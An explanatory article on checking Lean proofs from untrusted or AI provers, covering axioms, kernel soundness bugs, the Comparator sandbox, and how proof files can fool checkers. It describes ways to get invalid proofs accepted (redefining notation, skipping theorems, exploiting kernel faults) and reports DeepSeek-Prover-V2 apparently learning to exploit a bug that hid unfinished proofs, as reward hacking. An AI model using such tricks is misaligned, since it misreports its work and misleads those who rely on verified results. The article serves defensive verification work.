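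Adding an axiom that merely looks plausible is riskier, because it may contradict Lean's standard axioms. One example is the principle that if a function works on lists of every type, as list reversal does, then replacing each element before applying the function gives the same result as replacing each element afterwards. The principle looks harmless because such a function seems unable to inspect the elements, and in some programming languages it is a theorem. But in Lean, excluded middle lets us define a function that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and leaves every other list unchanged. If a list has one element that is not a number, replacing it with 42 before applying this function gives the empty list, while replacing it afterwards gives a list containing 42.

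### What supports Lean's logic

The main evidence for Lean's logic is a proof in Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean* (abstract reproduced in Broekhoff 2025, *Don't trust, verify*). It shows that Lean is consistent if the usual set theory, ZFC, remains consistent when we add any finite number of *inaccessible cardinals*. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory, such as taking all subsets. The sets below an inaccessible cardinal form a small universe that satisfies all the axioms of ZFC.

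The proof interprets Lean in set theory. Each type becomes a set, and a function type becomes a set of functions. A true proposition becomes a set with one member, and a false one becomes the empty set. Lean's universes become the small universes below inaccessible cardinals, which is why the proof needs so many of these cardinals. Carneiro checked that every rule of the logic respects this interpretation, so a Lean proof of a contradiction would give a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

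The thesis covers Lean 3, but the current version is Lean 4. Carneiro writes that the proof no longer applies directly, because nested inductive types and a new equality rule for structures change the theory significantly. In a small example from Broekhoff, Lean 4 treats any two terms of a single-member type such as `Unit` as definitionally equal, while the rules in the thesis do not. According to Carneiro, a dissertation by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. The Lean manual's remark that the standard axioms are "known to be consistent" is a little too strong, because the proof supports only most of Lean 4's logic and has always depended on set theory.

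The consistency of Rocq's logic has similar support. *Does proof of coq consistency need axiom of choice?*, a discussion on the Rocq forum, cites a 2011 proof by Lee and Werner that uses ZF with suitable large cardinals. In a later thesis, Timany additionally assumes the axiom of choice and remarks that it is unclear how Lee and Werner avoided it.

Higher-order logic, which HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL use, requires much weaker assumptions. Its basic types are the truth values and an infinite type, and its other types come from forming function types and selecting subsets. ZFC proves that there is a set for each of these types, so it proves the logic consistent without inaccessible cardinals. But higher-order logic lacks Lean's series of universes, which is convenient for very abstract mathematics.

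### Consistent systems can still prove false theorems

The judge needs theorems to be true, and Lean's consistency alone doesn't always guarantee that. Consistency is enough for a claim such as the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh conjecture, which says that no whole number has a certain property that can be checked by calculation. If the claim were false, Lean could verify a counterexample, which would contradict any Lean proof of the claim. So if Lean is consistent and proves the claim, the claim is true.

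The twin prime conjecture is different, because no single calculation could refute it. It says that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, use this conjecture to ask what a judge could conclude from a Lean proof. They point out that if ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". The enlarged theory proves that a contradiction can be derived from ZFC, which is false if ZFC is consistent.

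Rute (2025) asked on the Lean chat server, *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* Bresolin and Mamino prove that Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements of *second-order arithmetic*, which can refer to all natural numbers and all sets of natural numbers.

The proof of one direction starts with a set-theoretic proof and carries it out in a model of set theory that Benjamin Werner built inside type theory. A proof checked in Lean 4 shows that the model's natural numbers match Lean's own, so the theorem holds for Lean's numbers as well. The proof of the other direction uses Carneiro's interpretation of Lean in set theory, so the result has the same gap for Lean 4's additions.

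Second-order arithmetic covers much mathematics, because a set of natural numbers can encode a real number. It cannot express a claim about all functions from the reals to the reals. For most famous conjectures in number theory, however, a judge who trusts this set theory has nearly as much reason to trust a Lean proof.

### What Gödel's theorem does and does not imply

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Lean meets both conditions, so if it is consistent, any proof of its consistency must assume something that Lean cannot prove.

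The theorem also explains why Carneiro's assumption cannot be weakened. For each number n, Lean can construct a model of ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, and so prove that theory consistent. If ZFC with five inaccessible cardinals could prove Lean consistent, it could also prove its own consistency, because a contradiction in it would produce one in Lean. Gödel's theorem rules this out, and the same argument works for any other fixed number.

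The judge can't remove every assumption by adding another proof. He eventually has to accept a strong theory for other reasons, for instance because mathematicians understand what it describes and have long used it without finding a contradiction. Readers of ordinary mathematics are in the same position, though journals rarely mention it.

Gödel's theorem gives the judge no particular reason to doubt Lean. A proof in Lean that Lean is consistent would not help him, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a kernel's code follows the rules of the logic, which is a separate claim from the consistency of those rules.

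### Definitions can also cause contradictions

In *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015), Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described a fault that came from how Isabelle treated definitions. A list of axioms would not have revealed this fault.

A definition is normally harmless because it only introduces a name for something that already exists. Isabelle also allows a more flexible kind, called *overloading*, in which a user declares a constant such as "zero" first and defines it later, separately for integers, matrices and other types. Overloading makes circular definitions possible, so Isabelle checked that no constant depended on itself. But the check only followed dependencies directly from one constant to another and missed those that passed through a type.

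Kunčar and Popescu showed how to get a contradiction in Isabelle without adding any axioms. They declared a truth value c without defining it, defined a type T whose members are "true" and c, and then defined c as the claim that T has at least two different members. Isabelle accepted each definition. If c is true, T's only member is "true", so c is false. If c is false, T has two members, so c is true.

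"A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL" proves that Isabelle/HOL is consistent if no two definitions of a constant overlap and every chain of dependencies through constants and types ends. Isabelle's developers responded by including type definitions in the system's check for cycles, starting with the 2016 release. The logic had been sound, so a judge who had read only the consistency proof for higher-order logic would not have known that circular definitions passing through types could make the system inconsistent. He can rely on a consistency proof only if it covers the ways in which users can extend the system.

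Lean avoids this kind of cycle because an ordinary definition can use only constants that the kernel has already accepted. Lean's inductive types are more like Isabelle's risky case, so the kernel checks each declaration.

### Native evaluation

Some proofs depend on calculations that the kernel would take too long to run. With *native evaluation*, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it and adds the result as an axiom. Users can do this with the tactic `native_decide`, which the manual uses to prove that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500.

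Native evaluation adds Lean's compiler to the trusted computing base, along with much of the code that the calculation calls. For speed, Lean lets a programmer replace a function's logical definition with a different implementation, for instance one written in C. The kernel never uses the replacement, but compiled code does. If the replacement disagrees with the definition on even one input, someone can use native evaluation to prove a false statement. The judge must therefore trust every replacement in every library that the proof uses, and an untrusted prover may have written some of those libraries.

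Up to version 4.28, Lean recorded every step settled by compiled code under the single axiom `Lean.trustCompiler`, which showed that a proof relied on compiled code but not for which results. Since version 4.29, `native_decide` has added a separate axiom for each calculation, so the judge can read the exact result taken from compiled code. External checkers still can't confirm that result, because they have no access to the compiler.

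In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem, complete with blue check marks. The fault was in a function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the function's logical definition gave the empty string, but its compiled version returned the whole string. Native evaluation therefore added an axiom that contradicted what Lean could prove from the definition. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation.

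The kernel checked the proof correctly, since the theorem did follow from the axioms used. The command `#print axioms` listed the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. A judge who allowed only the standard three would have rejected the proof without knowing anything about the string function.

The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Trail of Bits found it while trying out a code-review method with GPT-5.6, so AI systems can already help people find such disagreements. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. A judge who permits native evaluation has to trust that no other function the compiled code uses has a similar fault.

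### Choosing the permitted list

For a proof from an untrusted prover, the judge should permit the three standard axioms. He should add another only if he has read its exact statement and has his own reason to believe it. He should decide on the list before he sees the proof, as he does with the formal statement. Comparator has a setting for this list.

| What the judge permits | What he has to trust | What else it costs him |
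|---|---|---|
| the three standard axioms | Lean's logic | long calculations may be slow |
| axioms from `bv_decide`, a tactic for statements about strings of bits | also the compiler and the replacements in the standard library | external checkers can't repeat the calculation |
| axioms from `native_decide` in general | also the replacements in every other library used | the same, with far more code to review |
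| an unproved conjecture | the conjecture | the theorem is only conditional |
| `sorryAx` | anything at all | he has no theorem |

An axiom's name is not enough to identify it. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, a tool for checking a proof against a formal statement, permits only the three standard axioms by default and has a separate switch for `bv_decide`. Users can also permit native evaluation with a pattern that matches the names of its axioms, but the documentation advises against this for untrusted code because an adversary could give a false axiom a matching name. For axioms that the judge has declared, the tool compares the type as well as the name.

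If the judge wants a theorem that depends on an unproved conjecture, he can make the conjecture a hypothesis of the formal statement, as in "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then …", instead of adding it as an axiom. Anyone who reads the theorem will then see the condition, and the judge can't accidentally use the conjecture in other proofs.

When a prover submits a proof that uses native evaluation, the judge can ask for another that does the calculation in the kernel, which Lean supports with `decide +kernel`. If a single calculation is too long, the prover may have to divide it into smaller ones or find a certificate that is easier to check. The work on the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh conjecture used thousands of certificates but no native evaluation. Avoiding native evaluation makes more work for the prover and may lengthen the check, but the judge no longer has to trust the compiler to get the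 calculation right.

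## Checking a submission that may be dishonest

The judge now has a formal statement and a list of permitted axioms, and the prover sends him a Lean file. If the proof came from a colleague, it would usually be enough to open the file in an editor and see whether Lean reports any errors.

The Lean manual calls a submission *honest* if its author is trying to produce a valid proof. An honest file can still contain mistakes, even in its tactics and other metaprograms. Code is *malicious* if it goes out of its way to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the user's system, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this class. An AI system that has learned by trial and error which files a checker accepts may submit the same file a cheat would write.

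### A proof file is a program

To get a proof term, Lean has to run the prover's tactics and metaprograms, and these can do anything the judge's user account allows. In *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), a thread on the Lean chat server, Niels Voss warned that a file could alter the judge's copy of Lean so that it always accepted certain proofs. After such an attack, no further check on the same machine can be trusted. Carneiro added that some code runs as soon as the file containing it is imported, so the judge can trigger it just by loading a library.

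A file can also leave the machine alone and change what the judge sees or what reaches the kernel:

- It can change the meaning of a symbol. Rute gave an example in which + between natural numbers stands for multiplication, so that "1 + 0 = 0" is a true theorem. Lean still prints it in the ordinary notation.
- It can change a keyword so that Lean skips every later theorem and reports no errors. According to Kim Morrison in *What are all the checks in Mathlib* (Rute, 2025), this takes only a couple of lines.
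- It can slip an unchecked theorem into Lean's list of accepted declarations, or switch off the kernel's check with an option meant for debugging.

Voss recalled a suggestion to think of Lean as a proof compiler instead of a proof checker. The prover's file is then a source program, and its output is a proof term. The judge runs the file somewhere it can do no harm and checks the proof term with a program that the file has never touched.

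### Four checks, from the editor to Comparator

The manual describes four checks. Each one adds to the protection of those above it in the table.

| Check | What it adds | What can get past it | What the judge still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue double check marks | catches unfinished proofs and mistakes in tactics | unfinished lemmas and extra axioms in other files | the authors of the file and its libraries |
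| `#print axioms` | catches unfinished lemmas and extra axioms | theorems that skipped the kernel | the honesty of the same authors |
| lean4checker | catches theorems that skipped the kernel | a changed or missing theorem, or an attack on his computer | that none of the authors is a determined attacker |
| Comparator | catches changed or missing theorems and contains attacks | a mistake in his own statement, or an escape from the sandbox | his own file, the sandbox, Comparator, the logic and at least one kernel |

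The check marks mean the kernel has accepted a proof of the statement as Lean interprets it in that file. Building the project from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Rute's false-looking theorem passes both tests because it is true with + as the file defines it.

The command `#print axioms` can be wrong even without interference from a metaprogram. In May 2025 Thomas Zhu found that Lean 4.19 could report no axioms for a theorem with an unfinished proof. Lean still printed an error for the theorem itself, and the developers soon fixed the command.

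When Lean builds a project, it stores the accepted declarations in compiled files. The program lean4checker reads these files and runs every declaration through the kernel again, including those in imported libraries if the judge uses the option `--fresh`. This detects a theorem that a metaprogram added without a kernel check, as well as errors that can arise when Lean processes several proofs in parallel. But lean4checker doesn't compare the theorems with the judge's own statement, so it doesn't detect whether the theorem he wanted is missing or different. It also assumes that the compiled files have the right format, which an attacker can exploit.

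People who review each other's code can often manage without Comparator. Rute asked what mathlib checked automatically in May 2025, and Yury Kudryashov replied that it had no automatic test for extra axioms. The maintainers relied on Lean's warnings about unfinished proofs and would reject any contribution that declared an axiom. Kudryashov thought this worked well as long as nobody tried to fool them.

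The Lean manual recommends Comparator only for high-risk cases. The edition for Lean 4.29 gave proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards as examples, and the edition for 4.32 adds "unaligned AI". According to the older edition, Comparator used only the official kernel, so the judge had to trust that kernel's code. He can now run nanoda as well, which protects him if only one of the two is faulty.

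### Comparator on one small theorem

The FRO, which develops Lean, wrote Comparator for a series of AI mathematics competitions. Its author, Henrik Böving, described the design in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025). He assumes the judge's file is fine and the prover's is "arbitrarily evil".

Suppose the judge wants a proof that 8,051 is not prime. He writes a *challenge* file:

```lean
def Composite (n : Nat) : Prop :=
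  ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = n

theorem composite_8051 : Composite 8051 := by
  sorry
```

The prover returns a *solution* file, which repeats the definition and the statement and replaces `sorry` with a proof:

```lean
def Composite (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = n

theorem composite_8051 : Composite 8051 :=
  ⟨83, 97, by decide, by decide, rfl⟩
```

The proof gives the two factors and shows that each is greater than 1, and the kernel does the multiplication. A real solution might contain thousands of lines of lemmas before the theorem, and the judge would not have to read them.

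In a settings file, the judge names the two files, the theorem and the permitted axioms. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Comparator then takes these steps:

1. It builds the challenge file in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment. A program in this sandbox can read the judge's files but can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder.
2. It exports the compiled challenge as text, using a separate program called lean4export. This program runs in a tighter sandbox and can't write to the build folder either.
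3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. The prover's metaprograms run only during this build.
4. It looks up `composite_8051` in both exports. The statement must be the same in each, and so must every definition that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. Comparator also compares the built-in definitions that the kernel treats specially.
5. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
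6. It sends the declarations from the solution to the kernel, and also to nanoda if the judge has asked for that.

Suppose the prover changes `1 < a` to `0 < a` in its copy of the definition. The factors 1 and 8,051 then satisfy the definition, and the line that states the theorem is unchanged. Comparator rejects the file at step 4 because the two definitions of `Composite` differ. At the same step, it also rejects a solution that omits the theorem. Altered symbols and keywords don't help the prover because they don't affect the judge's file. Comparator rejects a false axiom at step 5 and a theorem that skipped the kernel at step 6.

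The export to text protects Comparator itself. Compiled Lean files contain memory addresses, and a program that loads such a file follows them without checking. A crafted file could therefore take control of the program and make it print a false acceptance. Böving's design loads these files only in the export program. An attacker who took control of that program could only send Comparator different text, which would still have to pass steps 4 to 6.

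Step 4 compares statements symbol by symbol, so Comparator may reject an honest solution whose statement is equivalent but not identical to the judge's. The prover can fix this by copying the judge's text. Definitions may differ only where the judge has left definition holes.

Sometimes a prover announces a theorem that nobody asked for, so there is no challenge file. Rute wanted a tool that would extract one from the prover's work. Böving thought that generating the file automatically from an untrusted source could easily go wrong. Rute also suggested a safer method for theorems that are easy to state, in which the judge writes the statement himself and uses the prover's theorem to prove it.

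### What Comparator assumes

Comparator's documentation lists six conditions:

1. The judge controls or trusts the challenge file, everything it imports and the project's build settings.
2. He has not already compiled the solution or any other hostile file, which could have altered the challenge.
3. He has installed lean4export and the sandbox program, landrun.
4. landrun works on his system, and the solution can't escape from it.
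5. The official kernel is correct or, if he also uses nanoda, at least one of the two kernels is.
6. He is not running Comparator from an account with special privileges.

The second condition is easy to break. Many people would open the prover's file in an editor before checking it, and just opening it can run its code.

The fourth condition also covers the operating system and the hardware. The documentation gives a launch command that guards against a known weakness in landrun on versions of Linux before 7.1. The judge can avoid relying on landrun for the solution if he gets the compiled files in another safe way, such as by building them on a separate machine. Comparator then doesn't build the solution again.

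The fifth condition can fail too, since a false proof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, has passed Comparator.

### SafeVerify, Rocq and Isabelle

SafeVerify is an older tool by a developer who uses the name GasStationManager. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the judge gives it two compiled files, his own and the prover's, and it runs the contents of both through the kernel. For each declaration in the judge's file, it looks for one in the prover's file with the same name, kind and type. By default, it permits only the three standard axioms. PutnamBench, a benchmark based on an American university competition, has used it to verify some submissions to its official leaderboard.

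SafeVerify has no sandbox, so the judge must provide one when compiling the prover's file. It also doesn't recheck imported files, so, as Carneiro pointed out, a prover could put malformed declarations in a second file and import it. This can't happen on the website GasStationManager wrote the tool for, which accepts only single files.

Rocq comes with a separate checker, `rocqchk` (formerly `coqchk`), which rechecks compiled files and the libraries they depend on, and can list their axioms. It does roughly the same job as lean4checker. The judge can make sure the theorem is the right one by stating it in his own file and using the prover's theorem as the proof. He still needs a sandbox, because a Rocq file can load plugins and write other files while it compiles.

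With Isabelle, the judge has to rerun the prover's whole file, which can contain ML code that runs in the same process as the kernel. A sandbox protects the rest of his computer from this code, but not the kernel, which is also inside the sandbox. He can state the theorem in his own file and use the command `thm_oracles` to see whether its proof relies on an oracle or has a gap. These checks protect well against mistakes, but are weaker against a determined cheat than checking an exported proof.

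### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In April 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover for Lean, in versions with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek reported that the prover had solved 49 PutnamBench problems, a record at the time, and 88.9 percent of the test problems in miniF2F.

The next day, in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), another thread on the Lean chat server, Wang Jingting, who had tried the small model, questioned two proofs in the appendix to DeepSeek's paper. They seemed to prove nothing of substance, and both used `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library and suggests what to do next. Rute agreed that something looked wrong, because one proof didn't use most of the theorem's assumptions. InfoQ (2025) reported similar concerns from Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI.

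Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, traced the fault to Lean's user interface. When `apply?` can't prove a goal, it leaves a gap, just as `sorry` does, and Lean should print a warning. But Lean 4.9, which DeepSeek used, printed neither the warning nor an error if the proof also contained a certain other mistake. Lean then dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel, and the file appeared to compile normally.

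Members of the community ran the usual checks on the faulty proofs in Lean 4.9.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| editor | no errors, and no warning about a gap |
| build from the command line | success |
| lean4checker | success, because there was no theorem to check |
| `#print axioms` | an error, because the theorem did not exist |
| a grading program for students' Lean homework | "Declaration not found in submission" |

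The axiom listing exposed the fault, but lean4checker, which is stricter in other respects, missed it. A judge who uses lean4checker should therefore also run the simpler checks. DeepSeek apparently ran none of these checks. Huajian Xin said the software for the previous version had relied on Lean's warning messages to decide whether a proof was correct, and he believed the new version did the same.

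The community identified three faulty proofs, two for PutnamBench and one for miniF2F. The other 438 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had published passed an axiom check. The faulty miniF2F proof was in the validation set, where the number of solved problems fell from 222 to 221 out of 244, so the test set score remained 88.9 percent. The faulty PutnamBench proofs were harder to count because DeepSeek had not yet published its proofs for that benchmark. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, suspected that there were more, since the paper described the same pattern as common in the small model's solutions. He asked DeepSeek to recheck all its proofs and report any change in the scores. DeepSeek sent its PutnamBench proofs to George Tsoukalas, who verifies submissions to the leaderboard.

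Morrison classed the fault as a user interface bug. It was not a soundness bug, because Lean had never accepted the theorem and no later proof could use it. An earlier change to Lean had removed the fault from version 4.13 onwards. Zhu then found a related case in the current version, and the developers fixed it within three days.

It is less certain that the model had learned to exploit the fault. Zhu first thought its combination of mistakes was a coincidence, but took this back after noticing that the small model brought in an irrelevant piece of set theory, which kept the error message from appearing. Chris Bailey, however, found it interesting that the model had apparently not used such a reliable trick everywhere. Leni Aniva thought DeepSeek had probably not trained it long enough for the trick to become dominant. Only DeepSeek's training records could show how often the trick had earned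 a reward.

### Why training finds faults in a checker

In *reinforcement learning*, developers let a model attempt many problems and adjust it to make rewarded behavior more likely. A prover usually earns a reward when the checker accepts its proof. If the checker accepts an invalid proof, training makes similar invalid proofs more likely, a problem researchers call *reward hacking*.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly a trick can spread. Suppose the developers collect the accepted proofs, train the model to imitate them and repeat the process. An honest attempt succeeds with probability t, while the trick always works. If the model uses the trick in a share x of its attempts, the share after one round is

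x / (x + (1 − x)t).

Start with one attempt in 10,000.

| Chance that an honest attempt succeeds | Share after one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1% | about 1% | about 50% | about 99% |
| t = 50% | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

On the easier problems, the trick needs 14 rounds to pass 50 percent. It spreads much faster on hard problems because honest attempts there are rarely rewarded. A trick is also easier to reuse than a proof, since a way to suppress Lean's error messages could work for any theorem, while a valid proof of one theorem may help little with the next. Real training is usually more gradual than this calculation, but it favours tricks for the same reasons.

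A model can exploit a fault without planning to deceive anyone. Rute stressed that it can find one at random and then learn to repeat whatever works. He also mentioned AI developers who were surprised that `sorry` has synonyms, presumably because their models had found them first.

GasStationManager advised laboratories to use the safest possible checker during training, but safe checking takes time. In October 2025 Comparator needed 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof about an Erdős problem. Böving guessed that training would need an answer within about a second, and Jannis Limperg pointed out that expensive processors stand idle while they wait. A faster checker could treat the theorems of a trusted library as axioms and skip checking their proofs. Böving was reluctant to add such a mode to Comparator because people would no longer know what passing meant.

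Rute proposed using a fast checker first and a slower, more secure one for important results. If the slower checker rejects a proof that the fast one accepted, the developers have found either a bug or a trick. They could also run the slower checker on a sample of accepted proofs during training, to catch a trick before the model has used it often.

The judge usually can't control how the prover was trained, but he can choose a stricter checker than the one used in training. If he uses the same checker, he may accept the kind of invalid proofs that the prover has learned to write.

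## Faults found in kernels, and what they allowed

Every check in Comparator ends with a kernel, and kernels have had soundness bugs. People usually demonstrate such a bug by getting the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, a proposition that should have no proof and from which every other statement follows.

### The record before AI search

Rocq's developers keep a detailed public record, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, of critical bugs found since version 8.0 (2004). The edition for version 8.20 (2024) has 55 entries, including six for bugs that were still unfixed. That is nearly three a year, while the usual estimate for Coq is about one soundness bug a year. The difference probably depends on what one counts, since some entries concern only the separate checker coqchk, or a command that omits something from a proof's list of assumptions, and a few concern false axioms in a library.

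Most entries give the faulty component, the affected versions, who found the bug, and how likely an honest user is to hit it by accident. Here are four of them.

| Fault | Versions affected | Risk by accident |
|---|---|---|
| wrong products of large integers on 32-bit computers | 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 | critical |
| missing universe constraints on some inductive types | at least 8.4 to 8.9 | moderate |
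| an error in the guard checker | probably version 5 to 8.1 | improbable |
| two names that became one when Coq translated them to OCaml, which allowed a confusion of True and False | 8.5 and its first patch | not given |

The universe fault shows how long such a bug can last. Its cause entered Coq in May 2006. The developers fixed one form of the fault in 2011, a more general form in August 2019 and another variant that November.

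Of the 55 bugs, 19 were in the conversion machines, the parts of Coq that evaluate expressions to decide whether they are definitionally equal. Coq has several, and the faster ones compile the expressions first. The checker coqchk doesn't use the faster ones, which is the main reason 27 of the 55 bugs did not affect it. Eleven bugs did affect it, and it is unclear from the file whether the other 17 did.

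Lean has a shorter history. The clean record that Carneiro reported for Lean 3's kernel covers about six years, because Broekhoff dates Lean 3 to 2017 and the official release of Lean 4 to 2023. By 2022, Lean 4 had a soundness bug in its handling of large numbers.

The LCF architecture has not prevented soundness bugs either. Paulson has described faults in LCF itself, HOL88 (an ancestor of HOL Light) and Isabelle. In these systems only the kernel can create a theorem, but this doesn't help if one of the kernel's functions is wrong or if the system accepts a bad definition, as Isabelle did until 2016 with circular definitions.

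### Bug counts and search effort

The length of these lists depends on how hard people have searched for faults as well as on how many exist, so it should not be used to rank proof assistants. Suppose kernel A has ten faults, and ordinary use has a 1 percent chance of exposing each one in any month. Kernel B has three faults, but its developers search for them and have a 20 percent chance of finding each one in any month. After a year, people will have found about one fault in A and 2.8 in B on average, so B will usually have the longer list despite starting with fewer faults.

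The list of known Coq bugs depends heavily on who was looking. One developer, Gaëtan Gilbert, found or helped to find 13 of the 55. If he had worked on something else, the list would probably be shorter without Coq being any safer. Enrico Tassi found another bug by running coqchk on a large mathematical library.

A kernel's design also affects where faults can occur. Of the 49 bugs the developers had fixed, 34 were in the conversion machines, the universes, the module system or the built-in access to fields of a structure. HOL Light's kernel has almost nothing comparable to these parts, so it has fewer places for such faults.

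Lean 3's clean record is good evidence that honest users were unlikely to prove something false by accident. It is much weaker evidence that a determined attacker could not have proved something false, because few people had any reason to attack a proof assistant.

### Claude Opus 4.6 searches the kernels

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin, with help from experts, used Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to search several kernels for faults. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel, as well as some lesser bugs.

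At least two of the faults credited to Stérin were in Rocq's guard checker, which has to confirm that every recursive call works on a smaller argument. According to VulnCheck's security advisory *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint*, a recursive function could pass itself to a second function, which then called it on an argument that was not smaller. The checker caught this when the second function was an ordinary definition, but not when it was also recursive. The other fault, which VulnCheck describes in a separate advisory, arose when several functions were defined together. The checker determined which arguments stay the same from call to call by examining each function's calls to itself, but not the functions' calls to one another, so an argument could grow undetected.

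Rocq 9.2.0, released on 30 March (Rocq, 2026), has neither fault. The first affected every earlier version, and the second affected only versions from 8.20 onwards. People writing honest proofs would rarely write such functions, so ordinary use was unlikely to expose either fault.

The seven proofs do not show what the model would have found alone, because experts helped. The failure of one model and one group of helpers to find a fault in Lean's official kernel is also weaker evidence of soundness than it seemed at the time. Within six months, people using other models found several soundness bugs in that kernel, at least one of which had already been there in March.

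### Two faults in Lean's kernel in July 2026

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. When the kernel checks a function, it creates temporary variables, as it did for h in `and_flip`. A finished declaration must not contain these variables, because one may stand for a proof that nobody has given. The kernel checked this for ordinary definitions and theorems but not for *opaque* definitions, which later proofs cannot unfold.

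Only a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the fault. According to the notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026), such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator's users were safe because Comparator gives the kernel an exported proof in a process where the prover's metaprograms have never run.

The second fault did reach them. It was discovered through the Collatz conjecture, which is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the procedure from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

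On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, made with AI assistance. It had no unfinished parts and used no axioms, not even the standard three, and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a fault in the kernel, reduced the proof to a short proof of False, and reported the fault as issue 14576.

The fault was in the Lean 4 kernel's code for nested inductive types, such as expressions that can contain arrays of expressions. To check one, the kernel declares a temporary type for the inner part. Some types have a parameter that none of their constructors mentions. The kernel dropped such parameters when it built the temporary type, so it never checked the expressions the prover had supplied for them. A prover could derive a contradiction by supplying a malformed expression there.

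Ordinary Lean files could not trigger this fault, because Lean's elaborator checks the parameter before the declaration reaches the kernel. A metaprogram could skip the elaborator and send the declaration straight to the kernel. Exporting the proof did not help this time, because Comparator exported the malformed declaration too and the kernel accepted it again. The list of axioms would have looked normal even to a careful judge, whose best warning would have been a sudden answer to a famous problem.

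The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements before they merged it. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), which contains the fix, give the date as 28 July.

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, sent to a security mailing list on 2 August, Brossard (2026) warned that the bug affected every version up to 4.31.0 and that no stable release had the fix. The second claim seems to have been out of date already. Brossard also quotes de Moura's reaction: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

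### Did nanoda accept the Collatz proof?

Accounts of the case appear to contradict each other about nanoda. Brossard reported that the forged proof passed nanoda, and concluded that rechecking with an independent program had not been enough. Paulson wrote the same in late July in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on his blog Machine Logic. According to Lean's release notes, however, nanoda did not have the bug.

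Both are right, because the proof exploited two unrelated faults. The official kernel failed to check the parameter that disappeared. The version of nanoda from a week earlier did check it, but had a fault in how it checked *projections*, the expressions that extract a field from a structure. A projection names the structure it expects, and nanoda did not confirm that the name was right. The prover's proof put a malformed projection in the place that the official kernel ignored, so the official kernel accepted the proof without checking the projection, and the old nanoda checked the projection but did not detect the error.

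Jeremy Chen had independently reported the fault in nanoda, Chris Bailey's checker, and it was fixed about a week before Gopinathan filed his report. A judge who had not updated nanoda during that week would therefore have accepted the disproof, which the latest version would have rejected.

It is less clear why the two faults were found at about the same time. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested that it happened because models strong enough to find the faults had become available. If the model did read the report, a prover can use each published fix, for a short time, to identify which checkers are still vulnerable.

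Lean4Lean, Carneiro's checker, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. The Lean Kernel Arena has since made the case into a test, *Test "nested-unused-param"*. Current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and Lean4Lean pass it by rejecting the proof, but the official kernel in Lean 4.28.0 accepts the proof.

### The security record and later fixes

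The Collatz fault is number CVE-2026-72844 in CVE, a public catalogue of known security flaws. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) reproduces the record, which was published on 20 August. The record lists all Lean versions before 4.32.2 and the first release candidate of 4.33.0 as affected. The fault's severity score is 6.8 out of 10, or "medium", slightly below the 7.1 that Brossard had proposed.

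The score takes into account that a victim has to build or import the attacker's project, which is a real obstacle to attacking most software users. But a judge who checks proofs from an untrusted prover does this with every submission, so "medium" understates the risk to the judge.

The first July fault also received a CVE number, on 24 August according to OSV's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026). That record lists 4.32.2 as the first safe version, but Lean's developers say they fixed the fault in 4.32.1. By either account, versions from 4.32.2 onward have the fix.

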